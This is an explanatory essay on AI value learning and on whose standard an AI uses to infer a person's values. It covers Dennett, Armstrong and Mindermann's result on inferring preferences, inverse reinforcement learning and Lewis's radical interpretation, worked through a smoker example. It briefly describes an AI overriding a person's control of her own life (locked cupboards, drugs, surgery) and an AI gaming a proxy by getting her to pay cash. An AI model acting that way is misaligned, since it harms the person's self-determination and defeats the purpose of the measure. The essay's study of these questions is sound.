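# Whose standards should an AI use when it works out what a person values?

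## What does it mean to read a person's values by one standard or another?

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI infer people's values from evidence, instead of having programmers specify them by hand. Most of the evidence is ordinary behaviour, including speech, and someone or something has to interpret it. For example, a woman smokes ten cigarettes a day, says she wants to stop, and has paid for a course on quitting. An AI helping her must work out what she values, and at least three readings fit these facts.

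- She wants to smoke. Talk of stopping is a thing smokers say, and she bought the course in a moment of guilt. On this reading the AI keeps her supplied, looks for a cheaper shop, and perhaps tries to get the course fee back.
- She wants to stop and keeps failing. Now the AI leaves cigarettes off the weekly order, puts the course sessions in her calendar and asks whether she has tried nicotine patches.
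- She wants other people to see her trying. The AI makes sure her family hears about the course, and finds her somewhere to smoke where nobody she knows will walk past. Whether she attends matters only if someone checks.

If the AI does her shopping, it has to decide whether to buy the cigarettes. It could ask her, and probably should, but she has already said that she wants to stop, and her ten cigarettes a day are the reason to doubt that this settles the matter. Taking her answer as final means trusting her words over her acts, and whether to do that is part of the dispute. All three readings may also be partly true, in which case the AI needs to know how much weight to give each.

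So the AI needs a standard for telling which of her acts, words and impulses show what she wants, and which are error, habit or noise. It can use her own standard, meaning her concepts and her views about what shows her wants. Or it can use an observer's standard, a criterion that comes from whoever is interpreting her, such as how well a reading predicts what she does.

### From behaviour to wants

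Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that work backwards from what a person does to the reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that would explain it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the difficulty of writing a person's preferences down by hand as the reason for using these methods. They usually assume that the person is approximately optimal, so that what she does is close to the best way of getting what she wants. Applied to the smoker, this assumption leads more or less straight to the first reading, that ten a day is about the right number for her. That reading uses an observer's standard, which was built into the assumption before the AI saw her do anything.

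Abdel Sadek and colleagues loosen the assumption by having their AI watch someone who is still learning, whose choices start out poor and improve over time. They prove guarantees about what the AI can recover for some ways of improving and some inference methods, and show that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. This helps with a novice at chess, but it is unclear how far it helps with the smoker, whose steady ten cigarettes a day doesn't look much like improvement.

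The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential account of how people attribute wants, beginning with *Intentional Systems* (1971). *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes three "stances" from which an observer can predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, the observer uses what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as when a cook foresees what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, the observer has to go back to physics. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and might say that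 a chess computer will leave your knight alone because it knows that taking the knight would lose it a rook and it doesn't want that.

An observer who takes the intentional stance toward something treats it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For people, Dennett starts with the desires for survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. The observer assumes perfect rationality at first and revises that assumption downward as the case requires.

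Two items on that starting list conflict in the smoker's case, since comfort favours the cigarette and survival counts against it. Her statement that she wants to stop ought to decide between them, and Dennett ranks a person's freely given word as the very best evidence of what she wants. But he also points out that language pushes people into declaring wants more exact than the ones they had, and that a person who keeps her word then acquires an interest in satisfying exactly what she declared. The smoker's statement may be more exact than what she wanted beforehand. Perhaps she would have been content with three cigarettes a day until she told everyone she was giving up.

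If the observer predicts that the smoker will stop and she doesn't, the prediction could have been wrong for several reasons. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes *Objections to the Intentional Stance* give a starker example. Someone must choose between slightly mouldy food and poison that looks like food, and she picks the poison. She may have believed that the poison was nourishing, or not wanted a long and healthy life, or had the usual beliefs and desires and still felt drawn to the poison. An observer using the intentional stance can see that the prediction failed but can't tell which of these is the reason. Butterfill doesn't think this is a deep objection, because Dennett was only setting out basic principles, but for value learning it is nearly the whole difficulty. The smoker may think ten a day is harmless, or like smoking more than she fears illness, or want to stop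 and be unable to. The AI is clearly right to leave the cigarettes out of the basket only in the last case.

Dennett acknowledges that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, the method gives no stable answer, and two rival interpretations of a person may do about equally well. But he thought radically different interpretations with equal support were a negligible worry in practice, at least for human beings.

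The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, is less relaxed, because a value-learning AI attributes wants to people in order to satisfy them, whereas Dennett's observer does so in order to predict. Armstrong, who has formally proved that behaviour alone does not determine a person's preferences, argues that a reading can be very good for prediction and useless as a guide to what the person would be grateful for. An observer can treat the woman's addiction as enthusiasm and still predict how many cigarettes she will smoke tomorrow, but an AI that buys her cigarettes on the same basis may do her real harm.

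The wants an observer finds also depend on how much of the world the observer's model has to cover. Charlie Steiner, who also works on value learning, starts in *Humans aren't agents* (2019) with a thermostat. In a normal house, it can reasonably be described as wanting the whole house at the set temperature. If the vents to the upper floor are blocked, it does nothing to unblock them and behaves as if it only ever cared about downstairs. Steiner then applies the same reasoning to himself. Among the foods of his distant ancestors, he would act like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. When Doritos are available he eats those, so a better model is that he wants things that taste good. If heroin were pumped into his brain, he would act as if he wanted more heroin, which is easier to predict from anatomy and chemistry than from tastes. Each successive model covers more situations and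 treats him less as an agent. He concludes that none of these levels is the one that contains a person's true values. Nicotine is a milder case, and the three readings of the smoker differ partly in which level they stop at.

### The person's own standard

"Her own standard" can mean three things, and they come apart.

One standard is the set of concepts she thinks in. When she says "stop", her own concept of stopping determines whether a nicotine patch, vaping, or one cigarette at a wedding is compatible with it. An AI that translated her wish into "less nicotine in the blood" would take away the patches, and she would say that it had misunderstood her. Steiner makes this point about the word "healthy" while defending his *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) against a critic. A person who wants to stay healthy is not specifying what each organ should be doing.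 At present it hardly matters whether an AI works from the word or from a list of healthy organ states, because both lead to the same recommendations. With more advanced technology the recommendations might differ, because someone who wanted to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wanted to preserve a particular state of her organs would refuse.

Her standard can also mean her view of which acts express a want and which are slips. She might regard the cigarette after breakfast as habit, the one after an argument as weakness, and the one she shares with her brother on Sundays as something she enjoys and would be sorry to lose. Another woman with the same record of smoking and spending might say that paying for the course was the slip. An AI that goes by a person's own standard in this sense would treat the two women differently.

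She also has wishes about how an AI should model her. These are meta-preferences, or preferences about her own preferences, including how others should infer, rank or reconcile them. She may want what she says on a calm morning to outrank what she buys at midnight. She may object to an AI that infers her wants from her pulse, however accurate it is, or to one that labels her an "addict" and explains everything else about her by that label. Steiner's own proposal, in *Goodhart: Endgame*, builds on this sense by having the AI learn how people want to be modeled and choose its model of them accordingly.

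An AI can follow the smoker in one of these senses and overrule her in another. A blunt friend who tells her, "You call it a slip, but you've done it every night since I met you," uses her concept of a slip but rejects her judgment about what counts as one. She might have asked for this. Many people want their friends to go by what they do and ignore their excuses, and a smoker who asks the same of an AI has a meta-preference that works against her own account of her slips.

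### Four standards an observer might use

An observer who goes by prediction picks whichever reading of a smoker's values best forecasts what she does. Dennett comes close to defining belief this way, since he holds that a person believes something if the most predictive interpretation of her includes that belief. Which reading is best then depends on what the observer is trying to forecast. "She wants to smoke" predicts tomorrow's cigarettes well, but so does "ten, same as yesterday", which doesn't mention wants. "She wants to quit" is probably better for predicting whether she will sign up for another course when her current one fails.

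Another observer might prefer the shortest description, because simpler explanations are more likely to be right. The usual formal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. An explanation that seems simple to a person may need a long program. "Thor is angry" looks like a brief explanation of a thunderstorm, but Armstrong points out that it is far more complex than electromagnetism, because people already have the machinery for understanding anger and a program would have to spell it out. He thinks that, for a system without human empathy, it is likewise simpler to assume that everyone is fully rational than to adopt the ordinary human picture of someone with good intentions and bad habits. Such a system could describe the smoker as wanting ten cigarettes a day, wanting to say that she wants to stop, and wanting to own a course, all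 of which she gets. This description contradicts none of the evidence, though hardly anyone who knew her would accept it.

The standard of ideal rationality covers two procedures that give opposite answers about a smoker. An economist may assume that she is rational and conclude from her behaviour that she prefers smoking. A philosopher may ask what she would want if she were rational and well informed, and conclude that she would want to stop. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is closer to the second. It argues that human values have a rational structure, so an AI can infer some of a person's values from her other values as well as from her behaviour. If the smoker cares about her health, that would be some reason to think she values quitting, even if she keeps buying cigarettes. What counts as rational is also disputed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*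 (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges what it describes as the dominant approach to alignment, which equates human rationality with maximising the satisfaction of preferences. An AI that uses this standard therefore has to adopt a definition of rationality before it can infer what the smoker values.

The last candidate is the ordinary judgement of other people. Armstrong describes it as an "empathy machine" that evolution gave humans, who agree so much when they use it on each other that its results feel like plain facts. I haven't surveyed the smoker's neighbours, but most would probably say she wants to stop and finds it hard. This standard often gives nearly the same answer as her own, since she uses the same machinery on herself. It is still an observer's standard, because when she and her neighbours disagree, it goes by their judgement. The neighbours may also disagree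 with each other, and Dennett allows that two cultures might attribute quite different beliefs and desires to the same person. An AI doesn't acquire this machinery just by becoming good at prediction.

### Whose values, and whose standard

Which standard an AI should use to work out a person's values is a separate question from the more familiar one of whose values it should serve. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide the alignment problem into a normative part, which is deciding what values to give AI systems, and a technical part, which is making the systems act on them. People who discuss the normative part often have in mind conflicts between groups, and a separate literature covers how to combine the values of many people. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, lists combining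 values as a separate task from identifying which values matter in a given decision.

Even if everyone agrees that the AI should serve only the smoker, it still has to choose among three readings of what she values. If it chooses by asking what her sister would say, it is serving the smoker's values by the sister's standard, without considering the sister's own wishes. Conversely, an AI that had read the smoker's values perfectly would still have to decide what to do about a neighbour who hates the smell.

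The choice of standard also affects what counts as a failure. Goodhart's law is the observation that optimising a measure tends to break its link with what it was meant to measure. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes this tendency in both people and AI agents once a proxy becomes the objective. For example, an AI that tried to reduce the cigarette purchases on the woman's bank statement could succeed by getting her to pay cash. That would be a textbook case of Goodhart's law if she wants to stop smoking, but if she wants her husband, who reads the statements, to see her trying, the AI has done roughly what she wanted. Steiner thinks that what counts as a failure always depends on the standard in this way. In his view, there are no true values to check the AI's result against, only other readings of the same person.

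## Do the facts about a person settle what they want?

If Steiner is wrong and people do have true values, nobody has to choose a standard. An AI could find out what the smoker wants the way a laboratory finds out her blood type. Her own opinion, her sister's and an economist's would all be guesses about the same fact, and the AI would use whichever was right.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue formally that complete knowledge of a person's behaviour doesn't settle what she prefers, even when combined with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Their argument concerns people who make mistakes, but behaviour leaves something open even for people who don't.

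### A smoker who makes no mistakes

Economists and machine-learning researchers have separately spent decades inferring preferences from choices, mostly by assuming that people choose rationally. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and identify the same foundational problem in each: several reward functions can explain the same observed behaviour.

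*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact extent of the problem. Suppose the AI already knows how the smoker's acts change her situation and how heavily she discounts the future (a factor β between 0 and 1). Let r(s, a) be her reward for doing a in situation s, and let Φ be any function that gives each situation a number. Then r(s, a) and r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β·E[Φ(s′)] lead to the same behaviour, where E[Φ(s′)] is the expected value of Φ in the next situation. More data won't distinguish them. For example, she would behave the same under a function that rewards only smoking and one that also rewards buying a pack but takes that reward back, with interest, by the time the pack is empty. The difference would show only if the world changed. If the packs she paid for stopped arriving, the second function would still give her a reason to buy them.

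Armstrong and Mindermann think this kind of ambiguity can be resolved in principle, because an observer who could watch a rational person in enough different environments would eventually tell the functions apart. The assumption of rationality already works well in some fields. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But addiction rarely affects which route a driver takes, whereas it may affect the smoker's choices, so an AI that helps her has to allow for the possibility that those choices are mistaken.

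### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts, a reward and a planner. The reward, R, represents what she wants by giving every act in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all her skill, bias, forgetfulness and weakness of will. The output is her policy, π, a complete account of what she would do in any situation. A planner and a reward are compatible with her policy if p(R) = π.

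They then make the AI's task as easy as possible by letting it know her whole policy, so it can already predict everything she will ever do. It still can't work out her reward function R. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the policy no matter what reward function it receives.

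Suppose the smoker can choose between a cigarette and nicotine gum, and takes the cigarette. At least four pairs fit this choice.

| Planner | Reward for the cigarette | Reward for the gum | What an AI serving that reward would bring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cigarettes |
| Anti-rational: takes whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Gum |
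| Indifferent: takes the cigarette whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Captured by craving: takes the cigarette when she craves one, and otherwise whatever has the highest reward | 0 | 1 | Gum |

The second and fourth pairs give the same answer about the gum, so an AI using either one would act the same way on that choice. They differ about the rest of her life. Under the second, anti-rational reading, she always picks the worst option, so an AI that believed it would take away her lunch and lock her out of her house. Under the fourth, she chooses well enough except when she craves a cigarette.

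Her friends would probably choose the fourth, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. If she really wants the gum and the craving keeps her from it, the AI serves her better whenever it overcomes the craving. The formalism doesn't distinguish between doing this with a tactful reminder, a locked cupboard or, at the extreme, drugs and brain surgery. They acknowledge that they have no way yet to represent mental integrity or self-determination.

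More evidence doesn't settle this. She has said that she wants to stop, but what she says is also behaviour, and each planner can produce both the statement and the smoking. Even behaviour that looks inconsistent counts as a mistake only under some assumption. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier blog version of the argument imagined someone who trades an A and an E for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A. The trader ends up where they started, minus an E. As the commenter noted, this is a mistake, provided the trader gets nothing out of trading for its own sake.

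The AI also can't find a policy that is safe under every interpretation of what the person wants. Its regret is the gap between how well she could have done, by her true reward function, and how well she does under the AI's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. This is a worst case over all reward functions, most of which nobody would attribute to a human being, so it is less alarming for the smoker than it sounds. But the AI's confidence that she doesn't have one of these strange reward functions has to come from something other than her behaviour.

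### Does the simplest reading win?

When several theories fit the data, scientists generally prefer the simpler ones. So the AI might list every pair of planner and reward that fits the smoker's behavior and choose the one with the shortest description, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't single out the sensible reading.

The proof starts from the shortest program that produces any compatible pair at all. Running that program gives a planner and a reward, and applying one to the other gives the policy, so a program for the policy alone needs hardly any extra code. Three other pairs are then cheap to build from the policy:

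- The planner that follows this policy whatever the reward, together with a reward of zero everywhere.
- A reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, together with a planner that takes the highest-scoring act available.
- The same pair with a minus sign in front of each part.

If the shortest program were a billion bits long, each of the three pairs might add a few hundred. So none of them can be much more complex than any rival pair, including the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate because they contain no information about the person beyond her behaviour.

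The minus signs also work on sensible readings. On one such reading, the smoker really wants the gum but her craving overpowers her, and every detail of her cravings is filled in. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before acting, the new planner and reward predict exactly the same behaviour and are almost equally complex, but now she wants the opposite of everything her friends think she wants. One of the two readings could be simpler by a small fixed margin, but which one would depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. No later evidence would change the margin, because both readings make the same predictions.

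The other half of the argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture, is that the sensible reading is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. A sensible reading has to specify how large each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include that difference and many others like it. For the smoker, it would have to include how much her craving distorts her choice after breakfast, after an argument, and on Sundays with her brother.

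Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that even a clever algorithm couldn't find the sensible reading in the policy alone, because people disagree about what is sensible. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Subjects who considered a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can change what people report about their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI can't just adopt a person's own assessment of her rationality, because that assessment depends on how and when she is asked. This problem affects the smoker's own standard as much as anyone else's.

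The simplicity argument has some weak points. Complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and one could design a language in which the sensible reading was the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they say that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. The proof is also specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who introduced Armstrong's blog version, considered the result suggestive but not conclusive about the techniques that machine learning uses in practice to keep models simple. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to measures that also count running time, but two of the three degenerate pairs require an extra assumption about what a planner can take as input.

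The conjecture is the part most open to objection. In a published review for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that the submitted draft made a strong assumption about the complexity of the sensible reading without justifying it, but found the reply convincing and raised the score. Other critics argue that showing a reading to be complicated isn't enough, because the smoker's behaviour is complicated too, and a brain that wants things and pursues them imperfectly may be the shortest way of producing it. Nobody has ruled that out. Even if it is true, the degenerate pairs are only a few hundred bits more complex than the sensible reading, and the sensible reading and its opposite are still about equally simple.

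### A physical person

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong takes up an objection from a forum user called Veedrac. Veedrac grants that simplicity can't separate a planner and reward from the same pair with both signs reversed, since both pairs are mathematical objects and a minus sign adds little complexity. But people are physical, and simplicity might separate a person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes with perfectly inverted competence. The second person would seem to need machinery for working out how to bring about a bad result, and then more machinery for doing the reverse.

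Armstrong replies that "this agent has these preferences" expresses a stance that an observer takes for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He calls this the preference stance. Unlike Dennett's intentional stance, it doesn't require the observer to assume that the agent is any good at getting what it wants. When people interpret one another, their stance comes from the empathy machine, which favours the well-meaning person over the inverted villain. It also helps them predict one another, which Armstrong thinks is because people's goals, their ideas about their goals and their ways of predicting one another all evolved together. The sensible reading therefore seems obviously true as well as useful, but in his words, "this is a fact about you (and me), not about the world". He doesn't think that even an AI that took everyone to be fully rational would be wrong.

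This explains very well why people find the smoker easy to read, but it is less clear whether it answers Veedrac. If a brain contains machinery for finding the best option and taking it, and nothing that inverts the result, that is a fact about its anatomy, and it would be true even if nobody had any empathy. Armstrong also claims more than his theorem shows. It shows that an observer can't infer preferences from behaviour and simplicity, but there could still be a fact about what a person prefers that this evidence doesn't reveal.

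Scientists often cope with gaps like this. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post that draws on the Occam's razor paper, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes the same predictions. No data will ever change the relative odds of the two theories, but in practice this doesn't matter because either can be used to make predictions. The choice of reading does matter for the smoker, because the four readings in the table predict the same behavior, but what an AI brings her will depend on which one it acts on.

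### Values as psychological facts

A realist about values holds that what the smoker wants is a fact about her mind. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx takes this view in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He represents a value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if she encountered it. People can therefore value things they have never thought about. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would prefer not to have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight.

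He can be confident because values depend on one another. Someone who cares about her health and believes that scorpions sting will want to keep them out of her bed. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

where r(o) is what o is worth to her in itself, and each Impact term is the difference that o makes, by her own estimate of the probabilities, to the expected value of some further outcome x.

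In an example with invented numbers, serious lung disease is worth −100 to the smoker and its absence 0. She thinks her risk is 20 per cent if she goes on smoking and 5 per cent if she stops, so the impact of stopping is −5 − (−20) = 15. Stopping is unpleasant in itself, which is worth −10 to her. Its total value is therefore 15 − 10 = 5, and she wants to stop. If she thought the risk of going on was only 10 per cent, the impact would be −5 − (−10) = 5 and the total 5 − 10 = −5, so she would rather go on smoking.

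An AI that reasons like this draws on much more evidence than one choice between a cigarette and a piece of gum. Whatever it concludes about smoking has to fit with her dental appointments, her life insurance and what she believes about lungs. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, a shopper who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the AI already has evidence that Ben hates anchovies, it should favor the explanation that he misread the label.

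De Font-Reaulx accepts that many different values are consistent with any given behaviour, and the structure he describes doesn't change that by itself. The formula works equally well with every sign reversed. If lung disease is worth +100 to the smoker and the unpleasantness of stopping is worth +10, the same arithmetic gives stopping a value of −5. Her values would be just as coherent as before. The AI can reject this version only by assuming that people generally act to get what they value, which is an assumption about the planner. It is a very good assumption that hardly anyone would dispute for people in general, but the question about the smoker is whether it holds when she reaches for a cigarette.

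His definition leaves another gap, because how she would judge a cigarette "if she encountered it" depends on when she encounters it. She might rate it 8 out of 10 at midnight after an argument and 2 on a calm morning, and both ratings are psychological facts about her.

### Looking inside the brain

So far the AI has had only behaviour and assumptions about the mind behind it. Realists can point to more direct evidence. De Font-Reaulx says that cognitive neuroscience gives "overwhelming empirical support" for the structure he describes. He cites studies in which the best explanation of motivation is that the brain computes expected values in a common currency of subjective value. If that is right, the indifferent planner in the table describes people poorly, since it doesn't compare options. The anti-rational planner also looks like a poor description, unless someone finds a part of the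 brain that inverts those values.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that looking at a person's internal reasoning can help, and they give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, which make a full house with the cards on the table. Bob can beat her only if he has the last two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that the odds favour her. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and her call fits both. If someone could read the program that Alice runs, that would seem to settle which reward she is after. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

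But the program has to come with labels. Someone reading it must be sure that the variable named "chance of winning" represents Alice's chance of winning, and nothing in a brain is labelled. Some labels are easier to justify than others. If a pattern of activity rises and falls with the strength of Alice's cards, it is reasonable to treat it as her estimate of them. "What she wants" is harder, because there can be several candidates. De Font-Reaulx distinguishes two. One, which he calls reward, is the brain's immediate evaluation of an experience as good or bad. The other is the total value the brain computes once it has taken the consequences into account. In a smoker, the first could easily favour the cigarette and the second the gum. He has the AI serve the second, and most people would probably agree with him, but a brain scan couldn't show that this is the right choice.

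In his blog version, Armstrong describes a simple machine that presses one button over and over. If an outsider presses a switch, the machine changes to a second button, and if the outsider presses the switch again, it changes back. It does nothing else. One can say that the machine wants to press the first button and that the switch works like coercive brain surgery. One can also say that it wants to press the second button and the switch frees it from an irksome obligation, or that the switch changes which button it enjoys pressing. All three descriptions fit the machine, even though everything about its mechanism is known.

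Nicotine acts on a smoker much like the switch. She didn't want cigarettes before her first one, and now she smokes ten a day. Someone could know everything nicotine did to her brain in between and still wonder whether it gave her a new want or interfered with her old ones. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought biology could decide such cases: if flipping the switch reduces the creature's evolutionary fitness, the switch has damaged it, and its earlier behaviour shows what it wanted. This test gives the answer most people expect about smoking. But it uses evolution's standard, by which contraception would also count as damage, and Armstrong and Mindermann note in a different context that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

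Evidence from inside the brain considerably narrows the possible readings of what a person wants. It would probably eliminate the anti-rational and indifferent readings of the smoker, which nobody found plausible anyway. It is much less likely to decide between the rational reading and the one on which craving captures her. Neuroscience might show that her cravings run through a separate system that is insensitive to her plans and beliefs, and many people would conclude that the cravings aren't her real wants. But that conclusion relies on a view about which systems determine a person's real wants, since a parent's love for a child may not be very sensitive to plans and beliefs either.

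### Where the missing assumption comes from

Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption of this kind normative. A normative assumption links behaviour to preferences, and the behaviour can't supply it. "People who say calmly that they want to stop smoking usually do want to" is one, and "a craving is not a preference" is another. Since people read one another all day with fair success, and the theorem applies to them as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share a large stock of these assumptions. (The philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson had earlier tried to state some of them as general principles of interpretation.)

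How many assumptions an AI would need is still in dispute. One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a handful would be enough. That morning he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself with it. If an AI treats this choice as evidence of what he wants, he argued, it can rule out the inverted reward function and the empty one, along with a great many others. Armstrong answered that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but there are so many bad ones that someone who adds enough examples to exclude them all has more or less written the right one by hand. The commenter wasn't persuaded, and neither of them had a worked-out list of constraints to test. Armstrong has since tried to supply the assumptions himself, through a procedure for combining a person's partial preferences into one whole.

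Another approach is to learn the assumptions from examples. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept that behaviour alone is not enough and train a model on behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. The model learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a theory of how people make mistakes. As the data grow, its estimates approach the best possible from the evidence, provided that the people it is later used on behave like those in the training set. It came close to the maximum score on an existing test of inferring rewards from flawed behaviour.

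This works when somebody knows the reward, as in a robotics task where the experimenters set the goal. To use it on the smoker, someone would have to collect the purchases of a few thousand smokers and label what each smoker really wanted. Whoever wrote the labels would already have chosen between the rational reading and the craving. They would also have to be precise. Schwarzer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even tiny errors in a model of how people act can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the rewards inferred from it.

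De Font-Reaulx ends with his own example of a smoker, which shows how much a realist may still have to decide. This man values smoking because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and he wouldn't smoke otherwise. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help him smoke, and leaves the question open. The AI already knows what the man wants, what he believes, and how the want depends on the belief. In the arithmetic above, stopping was worth −5 to a smoker who put her risk at 10 per cent and 5 to one who put it at 20 per cent. If the true risk is 20 per cent, the AI can serve the value the first smoker has now or the one she would have after reading the leaflet.

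## Whose idea of good sense does interpretation rely on?

When people interpret one another, they rely on shared assumptions that form a rough idea of what a sensible person believes and wants. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, several philosophers tried to say what that idea contains and whose it is. They disagreed about whether an interpreter can ever set aside her own idea of good sense.

Many of them had in mind strangers with an unfamiliar language and customs, so an invented ritual tests their views better than the smoker does. A man in a remote village has had a fever for a week. One night his relatives crowd into the house, and a woman in a mask sings over him for three hours, presses his chest and holds up a black pebble. A visitor saw her take the pebble from the river that afternoon, while half the village's children watched. The visitor's dictionary translates the villagers' word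 for what she does as "healing", and they take offence if anyone compares the ritual to their harvest plays. The fever lasts another three days. Nobody seems surprised, and nobody asks for the fee back. The visitor calls the ritual theatre.

### Lewis and the man called Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines getting to know a man called Karl from scratch. The interpreter has P, the whole physical truth about Karl, which covers how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in him is doing, his history, and what he would have done if things had gone differently. From P she has to work out three things:

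- Ao, Karl's beliefs and desires as expressed in our language.
- Ak, the same beliefs and desires as expressed in Karl's language.
- M, the meanings of Karl's sentences, and above all the conditions under which they are true.

Ao and Ak describe the same attitudes, but someone could know one without the other. She might know that Karl accepts the sentence "ownsnay isyay itewhay" without knowing that he believes snow is white. In the village, part of Ak is easy to fill in, because everyone will say in their own language that the woman did such-and-such to the sick man. The visitor has more trouble filling in Ao, because the dictionary's translation, "healing", is only a guess.

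This isn't advice for travellers, since nobody ever has P. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts about a person fix the mental ones, if they do, and the all-knowing interpreter is a way of dramatising that. His answer is that a general theory of persons connects them. It consists of platitudes that everybody knows, and he keeps specialist science out of it because "belief" and "desire" are everybody's words. He picks out six principles:

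- **Charity.** Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire.
- **Rationalization.** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, raising it had the highest expected utility of his options, by his own beliefs and desires.
- **Truthfulness.** He and the people he talks to try to speak truly and expect the same of each other. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl wants not to shout it when there is no lion, and believes there is one when somebody else shouts it.
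- **Generativity.** A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives his sentences their meanings.
- **Manifestation.** What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes, unless he has a reason to lie or keep a secret.
- **Triangle.** His attitudes are the same whether he states them in his language or we state them in ours.

The interpreter's own good sense comes in with Charity, because somebody has to decide what Karl ought to believe. Lewis says that we decide, and he has an answer for anyone who objects that this is only our opinion: "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" At its simplest, Charity would just give Karl our own beliefs and desires. He prefers a version that allows for Karl's different life. There must be some way of learning from evidence, I, and some set of basic values, V, for which these hold approximately:

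- I(our evidence) = our beliefs, and I(Karl's evidence) = Karl's beliefs
- V(our beliefs) = our desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) = Karl's desires

Karl can then be wrong about a great deal, as long as we would also have been wrong given his evidence. I and V needn't match exactly, since upbringing affects both. He may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

The order of interpretation affects how we understand the ritual. Lewis is inclined to complete Ao first, then meanings, then Ak. He would base Ao on everything Karl does and all the evidence Karl has had, and treat Karl's speech as just more behaviour. Lewis thinks starting from speech puts too much weight on language as a display of belief. The villagers' word for the rite therefore has no special authority at the outset. The interpreter first explains the singing, the fee and the offence at the comparison with plays, then gives the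 word whatever meaning fits that explanation.

One of the relatives may have come only for the food. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, changed his account to deal with exceptional people, whom he compares to a faulty pocket calculator. A certain electrical state counts as having a number stored in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model, and it still counts as that in a defective calculator where it does something else. Similarly, the best scheme for interpreting Karl's kind determines what his states are, even if a different scheme would suit Karl better on his own. The hungry relative's states are therefore labelled by the scheme that works best for human beings generally, or for some narrower kind, though Lewis admits that the choice of kind may be unclear. If several schemes tie, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the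 schemes conflict. One may then credit him only with what the schemes agree on or, more daringly, with everything that any of them assigns.

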